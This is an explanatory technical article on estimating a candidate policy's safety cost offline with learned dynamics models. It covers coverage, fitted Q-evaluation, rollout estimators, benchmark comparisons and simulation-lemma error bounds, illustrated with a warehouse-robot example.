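# Estimating a New Policy's Safety Cost Offline with Learned Dynamics Models

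## Safety cost, logged data and candidate policies

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a policy would perform, using data that another policy produced. A policy, such as a hospital's drug-dosing protocol or the software that steers a car, is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. One family of methods fits a model of the environment to the data and runs the new policy inside that model. When safety is the concern, the result is an estimate of the policy's safety cost, which is the sum of the numbers assigned to each unsafe event or state during an episode of activity. These terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions.

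### A decision process with costs

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the textbook definition. For example, suppose a robot carries bins from a warehouse's loading dock to the shelves. At each step the robot is in a state $s$, which includes its position, its speed and the locations of nearby people and vehicles. It takes an action $a$, such as a steering and speed command. The transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$ give the chance of each possible next state $s'$. A robot that takes a blind corner at full speed might have a 2 percent chance of touching a pallet truck one step later. The Markov assumption is that these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. The assumption fails when the recorded state leaves out something that matters, such as a person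 standing behind a rack.

An episode begins in some starting state and runs for a number of steps called the horizon, $H$. Let one delivery be an episode of 100 steps. Reinforcement learning ordinarily attaches a reward to each step, here perhaps for bins delivered. Safety work adds a second number, the per-step cost $c(s,a)$, and keeps it apart from the reward so that fast deliveries cannot pay for collisions. The robot incurs a cost of 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise. For a policy $\pi$, the quantity to estimate is the expected total cost:

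$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, c(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The expectation is over the episodes that $\pi$ would produce in the real environment. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later costs. With $\gamma = 1$, $J_c$ is the expected number of collisions per delivery. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at the hundredth step counts as about 0.37 of a collision.

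Papers differ on whether to discount safety costs. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a discounted sum, while *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) adds up the costs of an episode without discounting. The difference is easy to overlook, but a policy looks safer than it is if an operator compares its discounted cost estimate with a limit on the total number of collisions.

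### The budget, and which error is dangerous

The cost budget $b$ is the largest expected safety cost a policy may incur. The warehouse might set $b$ at 0.05, or one collision in twenty deliveries. A Markov decision process with a cost function and a budget is called a constrained Markov decision process. The candidate policy is the new policy whose safety cost we want to know before deployment. The decision to deploy it depends on whether $J_c(\pi) \le b$.

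Because $J_c$ is an average, it does not show how cost is spread across episodes. A policy that scrapes a rack once in every 20 deliveries has an expected cost of 0.05, and so does one that hits ten things in a single delivery out of every 200. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) defines an episode as unsafe when its summed cost exceeds the budget, and a policy as safe when its expected cost stays within the budget. Such a policy can still produce unsafe episodes, sometimes many. In *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, Kim and Jang (2026) examined strategies whose mean costs were all within the budget, and several had more than a fifth of their cost distribution above it.

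Underestimating $J_c$ is more dangerous than overestimating it. An overestimate leads the operator to shelve a useful policy or spend more on testing it, whereas an underestimate puts a policy that exceeds the budget into service, and the operator first learns of the mistake from the harm it causes. Gao and colleagues similarly argue that when the estimated cost is too low, algorithms that learn under a constraint select high-reward actions that violate it, because those actions appear safe.

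Kim and Jang measured how underestimating costs affects the choice of strategy. Their costs are resources that accumulate over time, such as treatment exposure or crew-hours, but they are compared with a budget in the same way. In a sepsis simulator with known true costs, they lowered the cost estimates by controlled amounts and tested two selection rules. A rule based only on the estimated mean cost picked an over-budget strategy in 28.9 to 88.7 percent of cases across the amounts tested. A stricter rule, which limited the estimated probability of exceeding the budget, never picked one when the underestimate was 10 percent or less, but did so in 0.7 percent of cases at a 30 percent underestimate and 33.1 percent at 50 percent.

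In their tumor simulator, one fitted estimator overestimated costs by about 9 percent, and the rule based on the mean never exceeded the budget. Another underestimated costs by about 14 percent, and the same rule exceeded the budget in 10 percent of cases. The rule appeared safe with the first estimator only because that estimator happened to overestimate costs.

### Why operators work from logs

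The direct way to learn $J_c$ is to run the candidate and count collisions. Levine and colleagues point out that collecting data this way is expensive in robotics and dangerous in driving or healthcare. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) notes that in medicine and education, patients and students are part of the environment. Accurate simulators of their biology or psychology are hard to build by hand, so any experiment has to be run on real people. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) gives the example of ships in the Singapore Strait, a crowded and narrow waterway where nobody can let a navigation policy learn by running aground.

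Rare harms also take many trials to measure. To show with 95 percent confidence that a robot collides in fewer than one delivery in 1,000, an operator needs about 3,000 deliveries in a row without a collision. If the policy is unsafe, people can get hurt during those deliveries.

Most operators do have a log. In tidy form, it is a list of transitions, each with a state, the action taken there, the cost incurred and the next state. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and colleagues, 2019) uses records of this kind, with one entry for the main objective and further entries for each constraint. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues holds more than 75,000 episodes from 38 simulated tasks, ranging from robot control to driving, with a separate cost entry at every step.

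Logs from real operations may not include a safety cost. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (2026), Li, Benosman and colleagues at Amazon trained control policies on the operational history of a large warehouse and evaluated them offline. Their objective covered throughput and congestion but had no collision penalty. An operator who wants a safety cost from such records may have to construct it afterwards, and Le and colleagues allow for this by defining it as a new function of quantities already in the data. For instance, if the logs include positions, the warehouse could count every time a robot passed within half a metre of a person, even if nobody logged near misses at the time.

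The logging policy is whatever produced the data, such as human drivers, an older version of the software, or several of these in turn. Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) note in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* that it is often a mix of machine learning and hard-coded business rules, so the probability with which it took each action is unknown. If the candidate acted exactly like the logging policy, the average recorded cost per episode would already estimate $J_c$. The candidate is worth evaluating because it acts differently, but the log contains no outcomes for actions that the logging policy never took.

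### Occupancy and coverage

Suppose the robot can reach the shelves by two routes that take equally long. One follows the quiet perimeter aisle and has a collision on 1 percent of deliveries. The other crosses a staff walkway and has a collision on 10 percent. The logging policy used the aisle for 95 percent of deliveries. The candidate policy sends 90 percent across the walkway to free the aisle for forklifts.

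| | Perimeter aisle | Staff walkway | Expected collisions per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 0.01 | 0.10 | |
| Logging policy's share of deliveries | 95% | 5% | 0.0145 |
| Candidate policy's share of deliveries | 10% | 90% | 0.091 |

With a budget of 0.05 the logging policy passes comfortably and the candidate fails. The environment is identical in both cases, and so is the cost of each route. Only the share of time spent on each route differs. That share is the policy's occupancy. For discounted problems Jiang and Xie define it as

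$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

where an episode that has ended simply stays in a final state that costs nothing. The expected cost is then the average of $c(s,a)$ under this distribution, divided by $1-\gamma$. An evaluator who wants $J_c$ must therefore get two things right: where the candidate goes, and what it costs to be there.

Coverage is the degree to which the log includes the states and actions that the candidate will reach. Jiang and Xie measure it by dividing the candidate's occupancy of each state and action by that pair's share of the data, and taking the largest ratio. On the walkway the ratio is 0.90 divided by 0.05, or 18. In their error bound for one standard estimator, the amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the largest ratio. If the logging policy had never crossed the walkway,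 the ratio would be infinite, and no number of aisle deliveries would reveal the walkway's collision rate.

Thin coverage can cause serious errors well before that extreme. In 1,000 logged deliveries, about 50 cross the walkway, and on average five of those end in a collision. By chance there may be only two. The evaluator then estimates the walkway's collision rate at 4 percent and the candidate's expected cost at about 0.037, inside the budget. With 50 crossings, two or fewer collisions occur in about 11 percent of logs. In those cases the evaluator would accept a policy whose true cost is almost double the limit, even with correct arithmetic.

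Experiments confirm that coverage matters. Fu and colleagues compared estimated with true policy values on simulated tasks. Where the data covered the environment well and the candidates resembled the logging policies, the rank correlation between estimates and true values was 0.69, with 1 meaning a perfect ordering. On tasks with poorer coverage and less similar candidates, it was 0.25. Kim and Jang measured coverage directly in their sepsis simulator. With 1,000 logged episodes, 26.5 percent of evaluation episodes included a state-action pair absent from the log, and the rule based on the mean cost exceeded the budget in 18.6 percent of cases. With 5,000 logged episodes, these figures fell to 7.7 and 2.9 percent.

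### Two estimators that use no model

Importance sampling reweights the logged episodes. At each step of an episode, the evaluator divides the candidate's probability of the recorded action by the logging policy's probability of it. The product of these ratios is the episode's weight, and the evaluator averages the weighted costs. A logged walkway delivery would count 18 times and an aisle delivery about 0.11 times. The method requires the logging policy's probabilities, recorded or estimated, and that policy must have given some probability to every action the candidate takes. Its weakness is that it multiplies ratios over all steps. Jiang and Xie illustrate this with a process that has one state and two actions, where the logging policy picks an action at random and the candidate always picks the same one. The log has ample data on both actions, but over 20 steps only about one logged episode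 in a million matches the candidate throughout, and every other episode gets a weight of zero.

Fitted Q-evaluation, proposed by Le and colleagues, avoids that product by working with single transitions. It estimates a function $Q(s,a)$, the expected future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the candidate policy from then on. The evaluator starts from an arbitrary guess and computes a target for each logged transition by adding the recorded cost to $\gamma$ times the current guess at the next state under the candidate's action there. A regression on these targets gives the next guess, and the procedure repeats. Averaging the final function over starting states yields $J_c$. The method needs no logging probabilities, but its function class must be rich enough to represent the target in every round. Jiang and Xie recall a classic result that the iteration can diverge even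 with infinite data and a class that contains the true answer. A larger class does not reliably help, so the method is hard to tune from the log alone.

### Reasons to prefer a learned simulator

The model-based alternative predicts the next state from the current state and action, then uses those predictions to simulate many episodes, or rollouts, of the candidate policy. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that when the states fit in a small table, a model built from counts is algebraically equivalent to fitted Q-evaluation, provided both use the same distribution of starting states. This equivalence no longer holds once there are too many states to count and a neural network has to generalize between them.

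A learned dynamics model has a practical advantage because predicting the next state is ordinary supervised learning. An evaluator can hold out some transitions and test how well the model predicts them. In *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, Zhang, Paine and colleagues (2021) used this test to choose among 48 model configurations, without any logging probabilities. Their best type of model beat the competing estimators on nine simulated control tasks, in both accuracy and policy ranking. Those tasks came from the well-covered group in the benchmark by Fu and colleagues, so the result shows how well a model can perform with good data.

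Other comparisons are less favorable to learned models. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) tested 33 estimators across eight environments and found that none was consistently best. Its results complicated the common impression that models are the natural first choice, and it recommended fitted Q-evaluation when data are scarce. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) adds that models can perform poorly when the state has many dimensions, since predicting all of it may be harder than estimating one value. Some applied work hedges by reporting several estimators. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026), for example, reports results from model rollouts, fitted Q-evaluation, weighted importance sampling and a hybrid of the last two.

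For safety, the stronger reason to build a simulator is probably that its rollouts return whole episodes, while standard fitted Q-evaluation returns an expected cost. The evaluator can count how many episodes contained a collision and how many contained ten, and see where on the walkway the collisions happened. Kim and Jang prove that the probability of exceeding a budget, unlike the expected cost, does not break down into per-step terms, so an evaluator who cares about overruns needs the cost distribution of complete episodes. A fitted simulator can also be reused for the next candidate policy or a stricter definition of a near miss, whereas fitted Q-evaluation needs new regressions each time the policy or the cost changes.

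## Fitting a dynamics model and rolling out the policy

To build the simulator, the evaluator first sets aside some transitions for testing. Zhang and colleagues trained on 80 percent of the transitions and tested on the other 20 percent. It is safer to split the data by whole deliveries, because consecutive steps are almost the same, and a model that has memorized one step will appear to predict the steps beside it.

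The fit follows the principle of maximum likelihood, which means the evaluator looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded outcomes most probable. In practice a training program minimizes the negative log-likelihood over the training data $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\ell(\theta) = -\sum_{(s,a,c,s')\in\mathcal{D}} \log p_\theta(s', c \mid s, a)$$

Here $s'$ is the recorded next state and $c$ is the recorded cost. Zhang and colleagues predicted a reward instead of a cost and treated it as one more dimension of the next state, because a separate weight for it would have been hard to tune offline. A collision signal that is almost always zero needs more care, as a later section explains. If the cost is a known rule, such as passing within half a metre of a person, the evaluator can apply the rule to the predicted positions instead of learning it.

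### The rollout algorithm

Zhang and colleagues give the procedure as a short loop. With a cost in place of their reward, it has five steps:

1. Draw a starting state $s_0$ from the starting states in the log, and set the episode's total $C_i$ to zero.
2. Draw an action $a_t$ from the candidate policy at the current state $s_t$.
3. Draw the next state $s_{t+1}$ and the cost $c_t$ from the model, given $s_t$ and $a_t$.
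4. Add $\gamma^t c_t$ to $C_i$, and go back to step 2 until $H$ steps have passed.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for $n$ episodes and average the totals.

The estimate is

$$\hat{J}_c(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i$$

In the warehouse, a rollout might begin with the robot at the dock and two workers near the walkway. The policy steers the robot toward the walkway at 1.5 metres per second. The model samples a new position for the robot and each worker, along with a cost of 0, and the policy chooses its next action based on those positions. Only the first state comes from the log, and the model generates every later one, so an error at one step becomes part of the input to the next.

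Deng, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *RoboFQE* that an estimate inherits the log's mix of starting conditions, which adds an error if the policy will face a different mix in service. For example, a warehouse log from the quiet months would start too few rollouts in crowded aisles to represent the busy months. The rollout horizon also has to match the length of the real task. If a delivery takes 100 steps and the rollouts stop at 50, the estimate leaves out any collisions near shelves the robot reaches after step 50.

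### Sampling noise and model error

Because the policy and the model both involve chance, two sets of rollouts give slightly different averages. The Monte Carlo standard error measures this noise. It equals $\hat\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the episode totals and $n$ is the number of rollouts, so quadrupling the rollouts halves it. Simulated episodes take little compute, so an evaluator can make the standard error as small as desired.

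That precision refers to the model's own expected cost, and the model may be wrong. For a given fitted model, the mean squared error of the estimate splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{J}_c - J_c)^2\right] = \left(J_c^{\text{model}} - J_c\right)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $J_c^{\text{model}}$ is the exact expected cost inside the model. More rollouts shrink the second term and leave the first as it was. Take the unlucky log from the previous section. Inside a model that reproduces it, the candidate's expected cost is 0.037, while in the real warehouse it is 0.091. With 1,000 rollouts the standard error is about 0.006. With 100,000 it is about 0.0006, and the evaluator can report a 95 percent interval from 0.036 to 0.038. The true cost is nearly two and a half times as high.

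Refitting the model can reveal part of the error. The evaluator draws deliveries from the log at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, then fits a new model to it and repeats the rollouts. In a typical warehouse log with 50 crossings, estimates from different fits would have a standard deviation of about 0.038, more than six times the sampling noise of 1,000 rollouts. Refitting can't reveal errors caused by gaps in the original log, because every resampled log has the same gaps.

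Published evaluations may report only sampling noise. *Beckmann World Models* (2026) compares seven robot policies over 300 trials each in a learned model and a reference simulator, with matching starting conditions. It notes that the results of a related test with 50 random seeds do not quantify variation from retraining the models.

### What each kind of model assumes

If there are few enough states and actions to list, the maximum-likelihood model is a table of counts:

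$$\hat{T}(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}$$

where $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the log contains action $a$ in state $s$, and $N(s,a,s')$ is the number of those times that $s'$ followed. The table treats every state-action pair separately, so the 50 walkway crossings carry no information about any other place. For a pair that the log lacks, the formula divides zero by zero. This is awkward, but it at least makes the gap visible. A neural network returns a prediction for any input, including one far from all its training data.

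The standard neural model is a feedforward network that takes in the state and action and returns a mean and a variance for each dimension of the next state. The simulator then draws each dimension from its own Gaussian. This design assumes that, given the state and action, each dimension has a single most likely value and the dimensions are independent.

The independence assumption can distort a safety estimate. Suppose the robot and a pallet truck brake toward each other and stop 20 cm apart on average, and each stopping point has a standard deviation of 10 cm. The log does not record whether the floor is wet. Both vehicles slide further on a wet floor, so their errors in the direction that closes the gap have a correlation of 0.9. The true chance of contact is about 15 percent. A model that draws the two stopping points independently has the same average and spread for each vehicle, but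 its chance of contact is about 8 percent. If the errors tended to cancel instead, the same assumption would overstate the risk.

The autoregressive model of Zhang and colleagues removes this assumption. It predicts the first dimension of the next state, then the second given the first, and so on, with the reward or cost last:

$$p_\theta(s', c \mid s, a) = p_\theta(c \mid s, a, s')\prod_{i=1}^{d} p_\theta(s'_i \mid s, a, s'_1, \ldots, s'_{i-1})$$

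where $d$ is the number of state dimensions. In the braking example, the model would first draw the robot's stopping point and then draw the truck's in light of it. Each single prediction is still Gaussian, but together they can represent patterns that independent bell curves cannot. The price is speed. For a simulated humanoid with 67 state dimensions, each simulated step takes 68 passes through the network, where the feedforward model takes one. Training costs about the same for both, because the recorded values of all dimensions are available at once.

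An ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same log from different random starting parameters. *ADM-V2* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to roll out an ensemble, in which the simulator picks one member at random at every step. This is equivalent to using a single model whose transition probabilities are the average of the members' probabilities, so it yields one cost estimate that doesn't show how much the members disagree. Rolling out each member separately gives several estimates, and their spread indicates how uncertain the cost remains given the log.

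The models in an ensemble of learned dynamics models may all make the same mistake. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), which uses an ensemble to generate unsafe examples for training, explicitly assumes that the true dynamics lie within the range the ensemble covers for every state and action. Logged data cannot confirm this assumption for states that are not in the log.

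Newer designs avoid predicting one step at a time. Lin and colleagues use an any-step model, which can predict several steps ahead directly from one state and a sequence of actions. *STITCH-OPE* (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025) uses diffusion, in which a network learns to remove added noise from training examples and can then turn pure noise into new ones. It generates short segments of states and actions, each starting where the previous one ended. Segments of eight steps worked best. During generation, a guidance term pushes the actions toward those of the candidate policy and, less strongly, away from those of the logging policy.

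This guidance requires an estimate of the logging policy, which plain rollouts don't need. The method's error bound also assumes a limit on how much more often the candidate takes any action than the logging policy does. Goli and colleagues warn that the model may produce physically impossible trajectories if the candidate often takes actions that the logging policy never took.

Video models predict camera images. In the approach Deng and colleagues describe, the policy acts on generated frames, and a separate vision-language model may assess from those frames whether the task succeeded. A safety estimate would need a similar model to detect collisions, and that model's errors would add to those of the video model.

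### Three scores for an estimator

To compare estimators, researchers take a set of policies whose true values they know and check the estimates against them. Most use three scores from the benchmark by Fu and colleagues, which goes by the name DOPE, short for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) and Lin and colleagues both adopt them. The originals apply to returns, where higher is better. For costs, where lower is better, they become:

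- **Normalized absolute error:** the average of $|\hat{J}_i - J_i|$ over the policies, divided by the gap between the highest and lowest true cost.
- **Rank correlation:** the agreement between the ordering of the policies by estimated cost and their ordering by true cost, from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one.
- **Regret@1:** the true cost of the policy with the lowest estimate, minus the lowest true cost in the set, usually divided by the same gap.

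A model can rank policies well without estimating their values accurately. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) explains that ranking depends on the difference between two policies' errors, so a model that underestimates every policy by the same amount still ranks them correctly. The paper adds that average correlation can be high even when the model picks a poor policy as the best, which is why the scores include regret.

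None of the three scores shows whether an estimate is too high or too low, which matters when deciding if a policy meets a budget. Suppose three policies have true costs of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.07, and the budget is 0.05. One estimator returns 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, and another returns 0.07, 0.09 and 0.10. Both get a perfect rank correlation, zero regret and a normalized absolute error of 1. But relying on the first would put two over-budget policies into service, while relying on the second would reject a policy that meets the budget.

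### The 2021 experiment and the DOPE benchmark

Zhang and colleagues used nine tasks, ranging from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run, with logs of between 40,000 and 3 million transitions. For each task, they trained a feedforward and an autoregressive model in 48 configurations, covering every combination of two depths, two widths, three levels of input noise, two levels of weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and two learning rates. They then ran the best model of each type through the DOPE protocol.

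The autoregressive family had better held-out likelihood than the feedforward family on every task. Its best negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was −7.21 on the pole task, compared with −6.81 for the feedforward family. On a task where a robot arm inserts a peg, the figures were −5.73 and −4.34. The table shows how well each method estimated the policies' discounted returns.

| Estimator | Median rank correlation | Median absolute error |
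|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | 0.90 | 9.7 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation (squared loss) | 0.70 | 27.9 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation (distributional) | 0.69 | 12.7 |
| Feedforward model | 0.64 | 30.1 |
| Doubly robust | 0.55 | 24.6 |
| Importance sampling | −0.17 | 44.3 |

The doubly robust method combines importance sampling with fitted Q-evaluation, and the distributional version of fitted Q-evaluation differs from the other version in its loss function and output. On these medians, the feedforward model does worse than both versions of fitted Q-evaluation, and the autoregressive model does better. A comparison with only the usual feedforward design would have favored the model-free method. On the peg task, the feedforward model had an average error of 121, compared with 9.7 for the autoregressive model, and ranked the policies worse than chance.

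Some failures do not show up in the medians. On the arm's ball-insertion task, the autoregressive model's rank correlation was −0.33, while distributional fitted Q-evaluation reached 0.63. Fu and colleagues found that the autoregressive model gave all the policies similar values on tasks where it did badly, while fitted Q-evaluation greatly overestimated the poor policies. If the same patterns held for costs, a weak model would fail to separate safe policies from unsafe ones, and a weak Q-function would make the worst policies look acceptable.

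Held-out likelihood is not always a reliable guide to which dynamics model will evaluate policies well. Zhang and colleagues used all 96 of their models for evaluation on four of the tasks. Models with good likelihoods generally ranked the policies well, but likelihood was not a good guide to ranking quality among models with poor likelihoods or within the feedforward family. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) reports no consistent relation between held-out losses and evaluation accuracy for agents built on language models. In one of its tests, true success rates fell from 15 percent to zero across five versions of an agent, while the estimates stayed near 54 percent. If each failed task counted as a cost, the estimated cost of the worst version would have been under half its true cost, since that version failed every episode. In another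 test, the estimates were three to six times too high but put the versions in nearly the right order.

These nine tasks belong to the easier, well-covered half of DOPE, where the logs come from agents in training and the candidate policies learned from those same logs. The harder half uses data from random exploration, human operators and partly trained agents, and its candidates learned separately. Fu and colleagues ran every policy for at least 1,000 episodes to obtain its true value. In the easier half, learned models and fitted Q-evaluation clearly beat the importance-sampling family. In the harder half, fitted Q-evaluation had the lowest absolute error and regret, but importance sampling and the doubly robust method ranked the policies better. No method had a good absolute error for a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, and none came close to perfect accuracy in either half.

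Importance sampling did poorly in DOPE partly because it had to use estimated logging probabilities. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) used the true probabilities and reported more accurate results for importance sampling and the doubly robust method than DOPE had. Records of the true probabilities are common in music streaming and online retail, but Deng and colleagues note that they are rare in robotics.

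### How the comparison stands now

Learned models have become more competitive since 2021 on the physics tasks of these benchmarks. Goli and colleagues compared their diffusion method with six others on five tasks, and it came first in 11 of the 15 combinations of task and score. Its rank correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.96, compared with 0.32 to 0.84 for a conventional one-step model and −0.03 to 0.89 for fitted Q-evaluation. Lin and colleagues rolled policies out for full episodes of up to 1,000 steps on 15 DOPE tasks. Averaged over those tasks, their model beat five model-free estimators and four other learned models on all three scores.

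For robots that work from camera images, however, the evidence favors fitted Q-evaluation over learned dynamics models. Deng and colleagues adapted fitted Q-evaluation to images by adding a pretrained vision network, and compared it with video models on simulated manipulation tasks. On the longest tasks, which allow 520 steps, its error in the estimated return was 5.63 percent, compared with 54.4 percent for the best video model. It also had lower error on a real robot arm. One plausible reason these results differ from those of Lin and colleagues is the size of the state. Their tasks describe the robot with 11 to 17 numbers, whereas a video model has to predict whole images and can go wrong in many more ways.

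### Tests of safety cost

All of these comparisons score estimates of return. The main benchmark for safe offline learning includes costs, but it measures how safe a trained policy is, not whether an offline estimate would have predicted its cost. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) and *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follow its protocol. They train a policy from the log, run it in the real simulator, and divide the cost it incurs by the limit. A result of 1 or less counts as safe. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits its success on the benchmark to accurate off-policy cost evaluation, but the benchmark results list only the costs that the trained policies incurred.

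Kim and Jang, in the previous section, compare estimated with true costs in simulators, but the costs are accumulated resources, not collisions. The closest test of predicted safety violations in a learned model is *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026). It studies a filter for robot policies that choose their actions partly at random. The filter samples several short action sequences, predicts the outcome of each, and executes the one with the fewest predicted violations. When the filter used an exact copy of the simulator to predict outcomes, safety improved for all eight pairings of policy and benchmark, by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points on two benchmarks. The study's learned models, however, ranked the sequences at a given state little better than chance.

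Choosing the safer of two actions is a narrower task than estimating the cost of a whole episode. A model could confuse two similar actions and still get the average cost roughly right if its errors cancel. The result is still a bad sign for evaluation, because a candidate policy differs from the logging policy in the actions it chooses at a given state. Those models could not tell which of two such actions was safer.

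There does not appear to be a standard test yet of whether a model ranks hazardous candidates correctly. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the usual remedies, such as a penalty for model uncertainty, do not supply one. It recommends that evaluations record the predicted and reference costs for every candidate and whether each one meets its constraint, then check whether the differences change the decision.

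The benchmark by Liu and colleagues already has most of what such a test needs, including logged costs at every step and simulators that can run any policy. A researcher could estimate the costs of a set of candidate policies from the logs, run the policies in the simulators to measure their true costs, and report the share of over-budget policies whose estimated costs were within budget.

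## How prediction errors grow with the length of a rollout

A dynamics model can predict one step ahead almost perfectly and still give a badly wrong safety cost for a whole episode. An exact formula relates the model's one-step errors to the error in the episode's cost, and shows which of them matter for a given candidate policy.

### The exact error of a simulated cost

Let $T$ and $c$ be the true transition probabilities and cost, and let $\hat T$ and $\hat c$ be the model's. The formula is simplest for discounted costs with no limit on the number of steps, the setting in which the first section defined occupancy. The model's cost-to-go, $\hat V(s)$, is the expected discounted cost from state $s$ onward when the candidate policy runs inside the model:

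$$\hat V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\hat c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat T(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat V(s')\Big]$$

Its average over starting states is the estimate $\hat J_c$.

Now run the candidate in the real environment and add up $\gamma^t[\hat V(s_t) - \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1})]$ over all steps. The second part of each term cancels the first part of the next, so only $\hat V(s_0)$ remains, and its average is $\hat J_c$. Subtracting this sum from the true cost gives

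$$J_c - \hat J_c = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(c(s_t,a_t) + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

Replacing $\hat V(s_t)$ with its definition, and writing the sum over time as an average over the candidate's occupancy $d^\pi$, gives the identity:

$$J_c - \hat J_c = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\Big[c(s,a) - \hat c(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\big(T(s'\mid s,a) - \hat T(s'\mid s,a)\big)\hat V(s')\Big]$$

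*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives the version for a known reward, which has only the transition term.

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, the total weight of the steps in an episode, and equals 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. For an undiscounted episode of fixed length $H$, the factor is $H$ instead, and the cost-to-go also depends on how many steps remain.

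The occupancy is the one the candidate would have in the real environment. If the candidate never enters the cold-storage room, the model's errors there do no harm, however large they are. Even small errors on the staff walkway count heavily, because the candidate makes 90 percent of its deliveries there.

The cost-to-go weights each error in the model's transition probabilities by its effect on future cost. If the model confuses two empty stretches of aisle, the two states have the same cost-to-go and the error cancels. If it confuses a near miss with a collision, the error counts almost in full. Errors can be positive or negative, so mistakes in different places can also offset each other. The next section discusses which sign tends to dominate.

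For example, suppose the robot has a 0.1 percent chance of a collision at every step, and a collision costs 1 and ends the episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the true expected cost is 0.090. A model that puts the chance at 0.05 percent estimates the cost at 0.047, so the policy wrongly appears to meet the budget of 0.05. The identity accounts for the whole gap of 0.043. The candidate drives for about 91 discounted steps, and at each one the model assigns 0.0005 too little probability to a collision, which has a cost-to-go 0.95 higher than continuing to drive. Multiplying these three numbers by the discount factor of 0.99 gives the gap.

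### The simulation lemma and its tight form

Nobody can compute the identity from a log, because it contains the true transition probabilities. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002, replaces the unknown parts with upper limits. Assume that costs lie between 0 and 1, that the model's cost is never off by more than $\epsilon_c$, and that its next-state probabilities are never off by more than $\epsilon_T$ in L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences. Moving 1 percent of the probability from one state to another changes two entries by 0.01 each, so the L1 error is 0.02. The lemma then says that

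$$|J_c - \hat J_c| \le \frac{\epsilon_c}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The square comes from the cost-to-go, which can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a perfect cost model and 1 percent of the probability misplaced at each step, the lemma's bound on the error is 99, barely below the largest possible cost of 100.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, call this growth quadratic in the effective horizon, while Jiang calls it linear. Both describe the same formula, which has two factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$. One counts the steps at which errors can enter, and the other is the largest total cost an episode can have. If a collision ends the episode and costs 1, the total cannot exceed 1, so the growth is linear. The bound in the example then drops to 0.99 collisions, but it is no more informative because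 the most possible is 1.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found where the classic proof gives too much away. It lets the model misplace a fresh 1 percent of the total probability at every step, so after 200 steps it has misplaced 200 percent. They track the overlap instead, meaning the probability that the real and simulated state distributions have in common. Each step preserves at least 99 percent of the existing overlap. After $t$ steps the overlap is at least $0.99^t$, which is 37 percent at step 100 and never falls below zero. Only the probability outside the overlap can produce a cost difference from misplaced transitions, and this gives

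$$|J_c - \hat J_c| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_c}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

In the example, the bound is $100 - 1/0.0199$, or about 49.75, which is about half the classic figure. The two nearly agree when errors are very small. For example, if the model misplaces 0.01 percent of the probability per step, this bound is 0.98 and the classic one is 0.99.

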